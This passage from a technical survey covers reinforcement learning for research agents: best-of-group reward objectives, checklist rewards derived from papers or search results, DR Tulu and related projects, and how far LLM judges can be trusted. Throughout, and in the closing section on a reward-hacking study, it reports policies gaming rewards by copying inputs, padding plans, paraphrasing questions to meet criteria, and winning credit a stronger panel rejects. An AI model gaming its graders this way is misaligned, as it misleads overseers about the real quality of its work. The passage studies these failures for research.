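The maths search used 500 ideas per model, while 40 epochs of reinforcement learning used about 10,000. Search has a structural advantage here because it keeps any good idea it finds, and a failed idea wastes only its own run. But the comparison is uneven because the search used Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, which are far stronger than Qwen3-30B, the model trained with reinforcement learning. The winning maths recipe appeared in the second round, when Claude Sonnet found that a simpler algorithm beat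 GRPO in this set-up and then tuned its settings. Sonnet and GPT-5 stopped improving early, and only Opus kept finding better ideas in later rounds. In a fairer test on the pre-training problem, which used GPT-5 for both methods, three rounds of search clearly beat 240 independent ideas.

### Rewarding the best of a group

Several training objectives from 2026 give extra weight to the highest rewards. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, train a model on one problem and keep only the best solution it ever produces. They weight each attempt by

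**weight = e^(β × reward) / average of e^(β × reward)**

With a small β, this works much like ordinary training on the average reward. As β grows, the highest reward gets nearly all the weight. Yuksekgonul and colleagues adjust β during training because a large value makes early training unstable and a small one later fails to distinguish between good solutions.

Their method also lets the model start from its earlier solutions. In one task, the model had to write a fast kernel (a small program for a graphics chip), and the fastest human entry took 1,371 microseconds. They tested each part of the method with the same number of attempts:

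| Training objective | Best time, starting from earlier solutions | Best time, starting afresh |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted towards the best | 1,203 µs | 5,274 µs |
| Average reward | 1,986 µs | 5,329 µs |
| No training | 2,061 µs | 5,352 µs |

The training objective made almost no difference when the model had no earlier solutions to build on. When it did have them, training on the average score was barely better than no training, and weighting towards the best scores cut the time by a further 39%. These are single runs on one task, but they are consistent with the success of evolutionary search, which also builds on its own best results. A run of 25,600 attempts costs around $500 for the language model. The method needs a graded score, so it doesn't yet work with 0/1 rewards.

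*CURIO* (2026) warns that this kind of weighting can steer the policy away from directions that score badly now but might lead to good results later. To counter this, it adds a bonus for output that a second model predicts poorly.

Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, avoid having to choose β. At every reward level, the rollouts that scored higher share one unit of credit equally. After sorting the rewards from lowest to highest, this gives

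**credit = credit of the rollout below + (reward − reward below) / number of rollouts that scored at least this much**

The advantage is a rollout's credit minus the group's average credit. In the group of 128 ideas above, 81 ideas share the credit for every level up to 0.307, and only the breakthrough gets credit for the last 0.011. Its advantage is nearly ten times that of an ordinary idea, compared with 1.1 times under GRPO.

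Ramasubramanian and colleagues tested the method, TailRL, by training a model with 1.7 billion parameters to rewrite slow C++ programs so they ran faster. The reward was the speed-up, or 0 if the new program gave wrong results. Before training, 74.4% of rewrites were wrong, 23.5% were correct but no faster, and 2.1% were correct and faster. With GRPO and RLOO, the model learned the safe option of copying the input, which guarantees a reward of about 1. The best of 1,024 attempts then averaged 0.98 times the original program's speed with GRPO and 0.96 times with RLOO. With TailRL, the best attempt was 7.7 times as fast as the original.

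TailRL also had the highest mean reward, at 2.92 compared with just under 1 for both GRPO and RLOO. Those two methods fell short even on the average reward they are designed to maximize, because copying crowded out the fast rewrites before the model could learn from them. The same may have happened to the ideas in Si and colleagues' experiment. TailRL's drawback is that a single attempt is less likely to be correct, which matters if nobody can test the output before using it.

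Objectives that favor rare high rewards amplify lucky measurements and undetected cheats as much as real improvements. Ramasubramanian and colleagues measured speed in a simulator, so random timing differences couldn't produce a false speed-up. But real training experiments vary from run to run, and in the nanoGPT problem one leak of future tokens could dominate an entire update. Anyone who rewards the best idea in a group should rerun it before training on it.

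Related methods optimise max@k, the expected best reward among *k* attempts. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) derives unbiased updates for this target on coding tasks. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) reports updates with 77.4% less variance than those of an earlier method. Learning for the best of *k* attempts seems unavoidably harder than ordinary reinforcement learning, since *Theoretical Foundations of max@k Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that it is in general *k* times as demanding.

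Zou and colleagues preserve variety by lowering the reward for ideas from families that usually score well, while exempting the best idea from each family in the group. On a benchmark built from nanoGPT leaderboard records, the share of ideas from the most common family fell from 62% under GRPO to 34%, and the chance that at least one of eight ideas belonged to a correct family rose from 70% to 91%. Nobody ran those ideas, and the percentages are consistent with a test set of only 23 cases. In a test at Alibaba, where a coding agent implemented the ideas for a real recommendation system, the share of cases with a successful idea among the top three rose from 79% to 83%.

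### Checklists taken from published papers

Most research has no experiment as quick as a 25-minute training run. A medical trial can take years, and testing bad plans on patients to generate a reward would be unacceptable. Goel and colleagues therefore take their criteria from published papers.

Llama 4 Maverick reads a paper and, for up to three of its insights, writes a research goal, 15 requirements for a good plan and a reference solution. Claude Sonnet 4 then cuts each list of requirements to ten and keeps the best set. For machine learning, this produced 6,872 training goals from conference papers. One goal is to build a system that improves the documentation of software tools so that language models can use them better. Its checklist requires the system to be fully automated, to explore a wide range of ways to use a tool, and to recognise when further editing would do harm.

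The grader is a frozen copy of Qwen3-30B, the same model that the policy starts from. It can judge better than the policy can plan because it sees the checklist and the reference solution. An item counts as satisfied only if the relevant part of the plan also follows seven general guidelines, which cover faults such as vagueness, overlooked flaws and wasted effort. The reward is

**reward = satisfied items / all items − 1 (if the plan breaks the format rules)**

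The format rules limit the plan to 750 words. In early experiments without a limit, plans grew much longer, because a long plan is more likely to touch on every checklist item.

Both the checklists and the guidelines helped. In tests with a smaller policy, a stronger judge marked 29.7% of items as satisfied after training with the full reward, compared with 20.9% without the checklists and 19.8% without the guidelines. Imitating the reference solutions lowered the plans' score from 12.0% to 3.4%.

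Goel and colleagues then asked 25 machine-learning experts to compare plans from before and after training for 100 goals, with three experts per goal. These are the shares of comparisons that the trained model won:

| Question | Trained model preferred |
|---|---|
| More useful overall | 70.0% |
| Meets the requirements better | 77.1% |
| Sounder investigation | 72.5% |
| Likely to lead to better results | 73.4% |
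| Clearer to carry out | 43.7% |
| More feasible, with less needless complexity | 36.4% |

The overall gain was modest, from 7.3 to 7.9 on a ten-point scale. The plans also became more complicated, partly because the grader gave them better marks for efficient use of money and effort as training went on, while Claude Sonnet 4 gave them worse ones. After about 120 steps, the grader's overall scores kept rising without matching gains in Claude's scores, so Goel and colleagues used the model from step 100.

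Models can also exploit the checklists. *PaperGym* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that 11.9% to 34.1% of the criteria in existing datasets of this kind can be inferred from the question alone, so a model can earn reward by paraphrasing the question. For example, the documentation goal states that the system should be fully automated, and full automation is also a checklist item. Checking stated constraints is reasonable because models often ignore them, but a plan that only promises full automation may satisfy the judge as well as a design that achieves it.

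*PaperGym* takes the question from a paper's aims and background, and the criteria from its method and experiments. This reduces the share of inferable criteria to 3.7%. In three-way comparisons, a model trained on this data won 58.1% of the time, compared with 28.2% for one trained on another checklist dataset. A good plan that takes a different approach will probably lose points, because the criteria are based on one team's method.

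### Cost, noise and blind spots

Testing one pre-training idea takes eight GPUs 25 minutes, or about 3.3 GPU-hours. A group of 128 ideas takes up to about 430 GPU-hours and the full 68 epochs up to about 29,000, depending on how early the failed ideas crash. A checklist score requires only a language model to read a short plan. Wang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on four GPUs, with the model grading its own plans. Because checklist scoring takes less compute, it also allows training on a much wider variety of goals. Goel and colleagues trained on thousands of goals, while Si and colleagues trained on one prompt per problem. Goel and colleagues' model trained on medical papers also improved by 15% on machine-learning goals.

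An experiment tests an idea fairly only if the executor implements it correctly. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 coded its own maths ideas, 84% of them ran, compared with 42% when GPT-5 coded the same ideas. A good idea may therefore get a reward of 0 because of a programming error, and this affects complicated ideas most. Partial credit for code that almost works, as in the Kaggle experiments, could reduce the penalty, but it would reward the coding rather than the idea.

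Checklist scores are noisy in a different way. The experts rated 84% of the checklist items as necessary for a good plan, so the criteria are mostly sound, but applying them is harder. Even a jury of three stronger models agreed only modestly with the experts about which plan was better (kappa of 0.297, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Random disagreement does less harm than the grader's consistent failure to detect needless complexity.

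The execution reward can't give credit to an idea that helps only in larger models, and it doesn't measure novelty. The checklist reward can't measure whether a plan works. The experts predicted that the trained model's plans would lead to better results, but nobody carried out the plans to test this.

Expert forecasts of how well a research idea will work have a poor record. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers each spent about 100 hours carrying out an idea from either a human expert or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Reviewers rated the expected effectiveness of the AI ideas at 6.0 out of 10 before the experiments, and other reviewers rated their effectiveness at 4.1 afterwards. The human ideas scored 4.8 both times. Scores before and after execution were only weakly correlated in most cases, so even a judge that reproduced expert opinion perfectly would be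 a poor guide to which plans succeed.

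## Checklists that change during training: DR Tulu

Goel and colleagues could take their criteria from published papers because somebody had already done the research. Most questions people give a research agent have no such paper. For example, a homeowner who asks how well heat pumps work in cold climates wants evidence, a comparison with the alternatives and a conclusion. Two good reports on that question may cite different field studies and even disagree, so neither can serve as the reference answer.

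Trainers can store requirements instead of a text, but whoever writes the checklist has to know what a good report contains before seeing one. A language model writing from memory may miss the latest evidence, and it can't foresee every bad habit the policy will pick up in training. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems. DR Tulu is an open agent with 8 billion parameters, built mainly at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. Its trainers write the first criteria from search results, then add and remove criteria while the policy learns.

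### From a checklist to a score

The judge, OpenAI's small model GPT-4.1-mini, gets the question, the finished report and a single criterion. It grades how well the report meets that criterion with 0, 0.5 or 1. Once it has graded every criterion, the report's score is

**score = sum of (weight × grade) over all criteria / sum of the positive weights**

A criterion with a negative weight describes a fault, and a grade of 1 means that the report has it. Here is an invented checklist for the heat-pump question, applied to two reports that differ only in the last row:

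| Criterion | Weight | Grade, report A | Grade, report B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives measured efficiency below −10 °C | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Compares running costs with gas heating | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Explains when a house needs backup heating | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Copies long passages from its sources | −2 | 0 | 1 |

Report A scores (1.5 + 2 + 1) / 6 = 0.75. Report B loses 2 from the same total and scores 2.5 / 6, about 0.42. A report that copied long passages and met none of the requirements would score −0.33. The divisor excludes negative weights, so a report that meets every requirement and has no faults scores 1, however many faults are on the list.

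(The judge's prompt asks how "appropriate" the report is by the given criterion, which is an awkward wording for a fault. A judge that gave a clean report full marks would trigger the penalty by mistake.)

### Criteria from search results and from the policy's attempts

Before training, a program searches the web or a database of scientific papers for each question. GPT-4.1-mini reads the top ten results and lists at least five things that a good answer must contain, linking them to passages in those results. These initial criteria apply throughout training. About 4,000 of the roughly 9,000 training questions come from a dataset that already has checklists, so the trainers used those checklists instead.

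Searching makes the criteria more specific. "The response should discuss benchmarks" takes no knowledge to write, and a report can satisfy it with a vague or invented remark. A more specific criterion, such as "The response should mention benchmarks A and B", names the facts the report must include. Shao and colleagues found that 56% of criteria based on search results were specific in this sense, compared with 22% of those a model wrote from memory.

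For each training question, the policy makes eight attempts. The larger GPT-4.1 reads all eight, including their search results, along with the current criteria. It then writes up to five new criteria that separate the better attempts from the worse ones, or none if the existing list already does so. A positive criterion might reward citing a relevant study that only two of the attempts found. A negative one describes a fault that has appeared in the attempts, such as copying source text word for word to make the citations look accurate. The judge grades the same eight attempts on both the old and new criteria, and GRPO turns the scores into advantages.

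In a small experiment, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, without tools, on a single request for a survey of retrieval-augmented generation (giving a language model search results to write from). The only initial criterion was that the survey should mention the paper that first proposed the technique. Some attempts contained unrequested Python code, which this criterion didn't forbid. When the criteria could change during training, GPT-4.1 soon added a negative criterion against irrelevant code, and attempts containing such code became less common.

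Without pruning, the list would keep growing, and each criterion requires a separate judge call for every attempt. With ten criteria per question and eight attempts at each, a training step of 32 questions takes about 2,560 calls. After each step, the trainers therefore delete any added criterion on which all of a question's attempts got the same grade. They rank the rest by the standard deviation of their grades and keep at most five.

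Deleting a criterion with identical grades doesn't affect the current group's advantages, so any loss would come when the question is used again. DR Tulu went through its questions about 14 times, so each question returned after roughly 280 steps. A criterion that none of the eight attempts met is deleted just like one they all met, although the policy might have learned to meet it by the next round.

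Ranking by spread also has a weakness, because it favours criteria that divide the attempts, whether or not those criteria matter to a reader. A criterion so vague that the judge grades it almost at random will also produce a wide spread of grades, and may be kept for that reason.

### Results on four report benchmarks

Qwen3-8B first learned to imitate about 16,000 worked examples, most of them by GPT-5, that included both short answers and reports. Reinforcement learning then used only questions that call for a report. Besides the checklist score, the model earned rewards for correct format, for making up to three searches, and for citations that support the claims they accompany.

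Shao and colleagues tested the agents on four benchmarks. ScholarQA-CS2 asks for summaries of scientific literature, HealthBench contains medical conversations, ResearchQA has academic questions from many fields, and DeepResearch Bench asks for general research reports. LLM judges grade all four, using criteria that people wrote or checked. These are the scores from the 2026 conference version of the paper:

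| Agent | ScholarQA-CS2 | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DeepResearch Bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 7B | 22.2 | −0.1 | 27.9 | 9.5 | 14.9 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch 30B | 46.5 | 46.2 | 66.7 | 40.6 | 50.0 |
| Qwen3-8B with DR Tulu's tools, untrained | 57.2 | 5.9 | 46.3 | 18.2 | 31.9 |
| DR Tulu after imitation | 72.3 | 38.1 | 68.5 | 39.0 | 53.9 |
| DR Tulu after reinforcement learning | 88.3 | 52.8 | 75.7 | 45.4 | 65.6 |
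| OpenAI Deep Research | 79.6 | 53.8 | 79.2 | 46.9 | 64.9 |

Reinforcement learning improved all four scores, by 11.7 points on average. It took 4,000 steps, 70 days and about 27,000 GPU-hours. Imitation had added 22 points in 136 GPU-hours, not counting generating the GPT-5 examples. More GPUs wouldn't have made the run faster, because the search services limited how many requests the agents could send.

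Most of DR Tulu's lead over Tongyi DeepResearch comes from citations, which the other open agents weren't trained to produce. The ScholarQA-CS2 score averages four parts, two for content and two for citations, and the other open agents get zero on both citation parts because they don't cite anything. On the two content parts alone, Tongyi DeepResearch averages 93.0 and DR Tulu 95.6. Counting only those parts would shrink the gap in the overall average from 15.6 points to 5.8. The benchmark is still right to penalize missing citations, because a report without them is worse for its reader.

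The near tie in the table is only approximate, because OpenAI's agent dates from 2025 and some of its scores come from samples of 100 questions. Shao and colleagues also wrote 47 questions about disease-causing gene variants, using facts that medical experts had agreed on. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro with search reported more of those facts than DR Tulu, although DR Tulu was competitive at supporting its claims with sources.

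### Search-R1's low score

Search-R1 averaged 14.9, which suggests that training on short answers doesn't teach an agent to write reports. On ScholarQA-CS2, its answers covered 9.7% of what the checklists required. This is unsurprising, because its reward in training fell to zero if it added a single word to the correct answer.

The missing citations explain little of this, since leaving out the citation parts would raise Search-R1's average only to about 20. The base model is a bigger problem for the comparison, because Search-R1 started from the older Qwen2.5-7B and DR Tulu from Qwen3-8B. ASearcher, another agent built on Qwen2.5-7B and trained on short answers, did even worse, at 10.3. Shao and colleagues didn't test an untrained Qwen2.5-7B with the same tools, so it is unclear how much of the weakness was there before training.

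Short-answer training doesn't always lead to poor reports. Like Search-R1, Tongyi DeepResearch and the 8B agent WebExplorer learned mainly from questions with short answers, and they averaged 50.0 and 44.4. Search-R1's low score may therefore be due more to its exact-match reward, older base model and small scale than to short questions.

Training on reports also improved DR Tulu's short answers. Its average on three short-answer benchmarks rose from 58.0 to 61.3 during reinforcement learning, even though that stage contained no short-answer questions. The earlier imitation stage had included some, so the model could already answer briefly.

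### What each part contributes

Shao and colleagues compared fixed checklists by training an early version of the model for 500 steps on scientific questions. The general checklist listed the same qualities for every report, such as thoroughness and few factual errors. A model without search results wrote the "closed-book" criteria.

| Checklist | ScholarQA-CS2 | Average of the other three | Average of all four |
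|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 73.4 | 48.5 | 54.7 |
| General | 80.6 | 46.2 | 54.8 |
| Closed-book | 83.2 | 46.3 | 55.6 |
| Search-based | 82.8 | 48.0 | 56.7 |

The model improved only on ScholarQA-CS2. On the other three benchmarks, its average score fell slightly with every checklist. Search-based criteria did best overall mainly because they lowered that average the least.

The training questions were scientific, like those in ScholarQA-CS2, which probably explains part of the pattern. The citation reward may explain another part. In the full training run, better citations account for 11.3 of the 16 points DR Tulu gained on ScholarQA-CS2. The trainers tested the citation reward only from step 650 onwards, when switching it off changed the average from 60.6 to 61.2. The model had already learned to cite by then, so the test doesn't show how much the reward contributed in the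 first 500 steps. They switched it back on for the last 650 steps because the citations were getting worse.

Letting the criteria change raised the average score on three benchmarks by up to 2 points compared with keeping the search-based criteria fixed. The gap grew during training, in runs of up to 2,500 steps. Rewarding attempts at random did worse than either, so running the training algorithm doesn't by itself explain the gains. Still, 2 points is a small gain for having GPT-4.1 read every group of attempts, and the results include no repeated training runs to show how much scores vary by chance. If the gap keeps growing, the method helps more in a long run like DR Tulu's than in a short one.

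A much weaker judge worked nearly as well. In one run, Qwen3-8B, the model DR Tulu started from, both wrote the new criteria and graded the attempts. After 1,000 steps the agent averaged 58.3, compared with 59.6 when the GPT models did both jobs. As with Goel and colleagues' research plans, a judge given the criteria doesn't need to be stronger than the policy.

A higher training reward didn't always mean better reports. When Shao and colleagues skipped imitation and applied reinforcement learning directly to Qwen3-8B, the model earned a higher training reward than the one that started with imitation, but did far worse on the benchmarks. The benchmarks use different criteria from those used in training, and the model may also have learned to score well with the training judge in particular. Within a single run, reward and benchmark scores usually rose together. The reward is therefore reasonable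 for tracking one run, but it is a poor way to choose between runs that started from different models.

### Other sources of criteria

Three more studies from 2026 get their criteria in other ways. Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, train a model to write checklists that agree with human choices between reports. RubricEM, by Li, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), extends DR Tulu's changing criteria from the final report to the planning and research that precede it. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPRUBRIC*, collect the evidence first and then write a question and a checklist to fit it. DeepResearch Bench is the one benchmark that all four projects use:

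| Project | Month | Criteria change in training? | Size of model | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | – | Yes | 8B | 39.0 | 45.4 |
| Preference-trained checklists | February | No | 30B | 41.8 | 49.3 |
| RubricEM | May | Yes | 8B | 43.0 | 47.8 |
| DeepRubric | June | No | 8B | 38.0 | 43.6 |

The gains range from 4.8 to 7.5 points, but they are only roughly comparable because the projects differ in their search tools, workflows and training lengths. DeepRubric's test also used only the English half of the benchmark.

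DeepRubric gathers evidence before writing a question, because a question alone rarely reveals everything a good answer should cover. A language model splits a broad topic into sub-questions, searches for documents on each one, then splits the sub-questions again. For coral bleaching, the first level might include causes, economic damage and restoration, and a lower level might include the cost of particular restoration methods. From the resulting tree of about 55 sub-questions, the model combines around five of the most detailed into a single research question and writes about seven criteria based on the documents it found. A second model, GPT-5.1, then checks that the question asks for what the criteria reward. It revised 91.5% of the question-and-criteria pairs and dropped 7.9%.

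An 8B agent trained on about 9,000 of these pairs averaged 68.3 on three benchmarks, about the same as an earlier DR Tulu checkpoint from step 1,900, which averaged 68.2. Training the agent took 750 GPU-hours, compared with about 9,700 for the checkpoint. Some of that saving is unrelated to checklists, because DeepRubric's agent searched a local copy of Wikipedia and a collection of scientific papers during training and never had to wait for a web service. The number of attempts is a fairer measure, and DeepRubric still used fewer, with 71,680 against 486,400.

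DR Tulu's final model, after 4,000 steps, averages 69.8 on the same three benchmarks in its own developers' tests. DeepRubric reached 69.4 after Zhu and colleagues doubled the number of questions and trained for twice as long. A second pass through DeepRubric's original 9,000 questions brought no gain, whereas DR Tulu kept improving over many passes through a set of about the same size. DR Tulu's changing criteria could explain this difference, because a question that returns with new criteria is partly a new task, but the two training recipes differ in too many other ways to be sure.

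Zhu and colleagues also kept their questions fixed and trained on different checklists for 75 steps. The average score was 67.1 with tree-based checklists, 64.8 with closed-book ones and 63.3 with search-based ones. DR Tulu found the opposite order for the last two, but its search-based checklists led by only about half a point on the three benchmarks that both studies used. The rest of their lead came from HealthBench, which DeepRubric didn't use. A handful of search results may be a poor basis for a checklist when the question covers several subtopics, because the results may all concern one of them.

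The comparison favours the tree because the model wrote each question from it, so the tree's criteria match the question more closely than any later checklist could. Revision also matters, since without it the tree-based criteria averaged 65.6, less than a point above the closed-book ones. Revision by the open model DeepSeek-V3.2 worked about as well as revision by GPT-5.1, so the benefit doesn't depend on using the strongest checker.

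A more direct test by Zhu and colleagues supports the use of evidence. They changed three to five facts, such as names or dates, in each of 750 reports. A judge can notice a wrong date, for example, when a criterion states the correct one. The judge scored the original report higher than the altered one about 94% of the time with tree-based checklists and about 87% with search-based checklists.

**Human preferences.** Lv and colleagues asked 16 experts which of two reports on the same question they preferred. At least three experts judged each of the 5,651 pairs, and the majority decided. Lv and colleagues then used GRPO to train a model that reads a question and writes a weighted checklist. A checklist earns +1 if the preferred report scores higher on it, and −1 otherwise. Smaller parts of the reward depend on the checklist's format and on another model's rating of its quality.

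The learned checklists matched the experts' preference on 65.7% of held-out pairs, compared with 60.8% for checklists written by GPT-5 and 48.8% for a general checklist, which is about chance. The test set has about 565 pairs, so each figure could be off by a few points. The experts agreed with one another on 71.4% of their judgements. Lv and colleagues treat that as a practical upper limit, but a checklist could score higher, because the majority view of three experts is more stable than any one expert's.

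These small differences in accuracy led to large differences in training. Lv and colleagues trained Tongyi DeepResearch with each kind of checklist, using a workflow divided into several roles. Its score on DeepResearch Bench was 41.8 before training, 43.4 after training on GPT-5's checklists and 49.3 after training on the learned ones. The gain from the learned checklists was more than four times as large, even though the model that wrote them saw only the question, without search results. This shows that criteria don't need to contain facts to be useful as rewards, at least on this benchmark.

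It also leaves doubt about what the agent learned. Experts comparing two long reports may be swayed by structure and apparent depth, which DeepResearch Bench also grades. If so, checklists trained on their choices would reward the same qualities. Lv and colleagues left the factual accuracy of the reports for future work and didn't review the individual criteria. The preferences only need to be collected once, but the judge has to run repeatedly. They used 192 GPUs for grading, six times as many as for training the agent.

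**Criteria for each stage.** In RubricEM, the agent works in four marked stages: it plans, researches, reviews its evidence and writes the answer. A judge compares several attempts at the same question and writes separate criteria for each stage, which change during training as in DR Tulu. Each stage then gets its own return:

**return of a stage = its own score + weighted scores of the later stages**

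Suppose one attempt scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2 for its four stages, from plan to answer, and another scores 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. A reward for the answer alone would reinforce everything in the second attempt, including its poor plan. If each stage's reward is its own score plus half the scores of later stages, the first attempt's plan gets a reward of 0.9 + 0.5 × (0.8 + 0.7 + 0.2) = 1.75 and the second's gets 1.05. Training then favours the first attempt's plan, while still favouring the second attempt's answer because it scored 0.6 rather than 0.2.

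During planning, the agent also writes its own checklist to guide its searches and review. The judge never uses this checklist for scoring. If it did, the agent could raise its reward by setting easier requirements.

RubricEM also adds reflection. After an attempt, the same model writes lessons, a judge rates how useful they are, and the best go into a memory that the model can consult in later attempts. The ratings also serve as a reward, so the model learns to write better lessons. The main tests didn't use the memory, so any benefit from reflection in those tests had to come from training.

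RubricEM's average on four benchmarks rose from 49.2 after imitation to 55.5 after reinforcement learning, compared with 53.6 for DR Tulu at step 1,900. (These averages are lower than DR Tulu's earlier ones because a harder benchmark, ResearchRubrics, replaces ScholarQA-CS2.) RubricEM was already 3.2 points ahead before reinforcement learning, having learned from a newer teacher, Gemini 3.1 Pro. DR Tulu gained more from reinforcement learning, 7.6 points against 6.3, though over more steps. On the three benchmarks the two projects share, DR Tulu's final model averages 58.0 and RubricEM 57.2.

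A matched experiment by Li and colleagues gives better evidence for the method. They started four runs from the same model, with the same search tools and judge, and trained each for 600 steps, which took about eight days on 16 GPUs. One run used DR Tulu's changing criteria for the answer only. Adding criteria for each stage improved on that run, as did adding reflection, and the run with both did best. The tests used 100 questions per benchmark, so small differences between the runs may be due to chance.

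RubricEM's judge grades all four stages of an attempt in one call, while DR Tulu's makes a separate call for each criterion. Li and colleagues estimate that using a single call cuts the cost of judging by 60% to 70%.

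## How far the judge of a report can be trusted

In DR Tulu and related projects, LLM judges grade the reports both during training and in the final tests. If the judges share a fault, the reward and the test scores can both rise without the reports getting any better.

A checklist reward can be wrong because the judge misapplies a criterion or because the checklist omits something that readers may care about. Comparing the judge's grades with those of people who use the same checklist on the same reports can reveal the judge's mistakes, but it can't reveal a missing criterion because the people are working from the same list.

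### How often judges agree with people

Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RESEARCHRUBRICS*, measured this agreement on reports by research agents. Experts with technical backgrounds, though not specialists in every topic, wrote 2,593 criteria for 101 research questions without help from language models. Each criterion has a weight from −5 to 5, with 4 and 5 reserved for essential criteria. A report's score follows the same formula as in DR Tulu, with "satisfied" counting as 1, "partially satisfied" as 0.5 and "not satisfied" as 0.

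Nine experts graded 303 reports from the commercial agents of OpenAI, Google and Perplexity, and three LLM judges graded the same reports. Sharma and colleagues measured agreement by macro-F1, which calculates an F1 score for each verdict separately and averages them. For the two-verdict version, they counted "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied". The ranges cover the three agents:

| Judge | Macro-F1, three verdicts | Macro-F1, two verdicts |
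|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.54–0.55 | 0.72–0.73 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.53 | 0.72–0.74 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.56–0.57 | 0.72–0.76 |
| Random guessing | 0.33 | 0.50 |

The last row shows the calculated score for a judge that guesses at random but gives each verdict as often as the experts do. If the experts give a verdict 20% of the time, the guesses for it have a precision and recall of 20%, so its F1 is 0.2. Each verdict's F1 equals its share, and the shares add up to 1, so the average F1 is one third with three verdicts and one half with two.

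Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without separating reports any better. But part of the rise in agreement of nearly 20 points from three verdicts to two occurs because a guess is more likely to match when there are fewer verdicts. On average, the judges are about 32% of the way from chance to perfect agreement with three verdicts and 46% with two, which is still an improvement, but a smaller one. *DRBench Pro* (2026), another benchmark for research agents, also found higher agreement with two verdicts for all three of its judges.

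The wording of the criteria also matters. Adding a few short examples to each criterion raised two-verdict agreement by 0.01 to 0.03. When a language model rewrote and expanded the criteria, agreement fell by about 0.2, to between 0.51 and 0.56, which is barely better than guessing. The experts presumably graded the original wording, so a judge that correctly applied an altered criterion could still be counted as disagreeing with them. The drop shows that the rewriting changed what the criteria meant, but it doesn't prove that judges can't apply criteria written by a model. It is still a reason for caution in training, where language models write most of the checklists.

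Other studies report higher agreement, but the figure depends heavily on what the human raters were asked to do. In *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026), five annotators read the judge's scores and reasons and called 97.5% of the scores reasonable. This is a much weaker test than grading the reports independently, because a plausible explanation is easy to accept. *DeepSurvey* (2026) compared verdicts on machine-written literature surveys and found a kappa of 0.646 between the judge and people, close to the 0.696 between two people.

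Sometimes people disagree with one another so often that a judge's agreement with them is weak evidence of its quality. For *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), 50 people with graduate training chose the better of two AI-written research reports. They agreed with one another 58% of the time, and a GPT-5.5 judge agreed with them 68% of the time, though on only ten pairs of reports. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) compared a judge with generalists, who knew the broad field, and with specialists in the exact topic. The specialists agreed with the judge more often about whether an answer was relevant (54.7% against 43.3%), but overall the judge's scores tracked the generalists' scores better. An agent trained with such a judge may learn to write reports that satisfy generalists but not specialists.

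### What a yes-or-no verdict discards

StepFun, a Chinese AI company, had trouble with "partially satisfied" verdicts while training a 32B research agent. Its *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) explains that a large judge would need dozens of calls for each report, which is too slow and expensive for reinforcement learning. StepFun therefore had a strong model grade reports and explain its verdicts. It then trained a smaller model to imitate those verdicts and improved it with reinforcement learning. According to StepFun, good criteria matter more for agreement with experts than a strong judge does.

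StepFun's judge originally gave one of three verdicts for each criterion, worth 1, 0.5 or 0. Strong models agreed less with one another, and with human experts, when the verdict was "partially satisfied". StepFun feared that this would make the reward unstable, so it now counts "partially satisfied" as 0 if the criterion describes something the report should contain, and as 1 if it describes a fault. A partial fault is therefore penalised as much as a complete one.

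The merge removes the distinction between partial success and failure. Suppose a criterion in the heat-pump checklist requires measured efficiency below −10 °C. One report gives a measurement at −5 °C and another doesn't cover cold weather. The first would get half credit on the three-level scale, but both get nothing on the two-level scale, so training no longer encourages the policy to make partial progress. If no attempt fully meets the criterion, it doesn't affect how the attempts compare. This loss is probably greatest early in training and on the hardest criteria. In return, going from partial to full success raises the score by twice as much as before.

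Splitting a criterion into narrower ones can restore some of the lost signal. If one criterion asks for a measurement in cold weather and another for a temperature below −10 °C, the report with the −5 °C figure meets one of the two. StepFun writes the checklists for its own benchmark this way. But Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, warn against splitting criteria as far as possible, because a confidently wrong answer can then earn credit for its parts. They recommend making each criterion the smallest unit that still means something on its own.

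StepFun shows that the reward rose during training, but it might have risen on the three-level scale too, so this isn't evidence that the merge helped. The finished agent scored 61.4% on the ResearchRubrics questions, where Sharma and colleagues had measured 66.4% for OpenAI's agent and 67.7% for Google's. That is a good result for a 32B model, but it reflects the whole training process, not only the merge.

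### What policies learn to exploit

Agreement on a fixed set of reports doesn't show how reliable a judge will be once a policy is trained to maximize its scores. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, using ordinary medical and science questions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO against one of two judges, the weaker GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. The model answered without searching, so the results don't come from research agents. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then graded the same answers on the same criteria, and its grades weren't used in training.

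Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit. They calculated what share of this new credit all three panel models rejected:

| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with panel before training, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with panel before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| New credit the panel rejects, medicine | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21% |
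| New credit the panel rejects, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28% |
| Macro-F1 with human experts, medicine | 0.763 | 0.802 |
| Macro-F1 with human experts, science | 0.745 | 0.801 |

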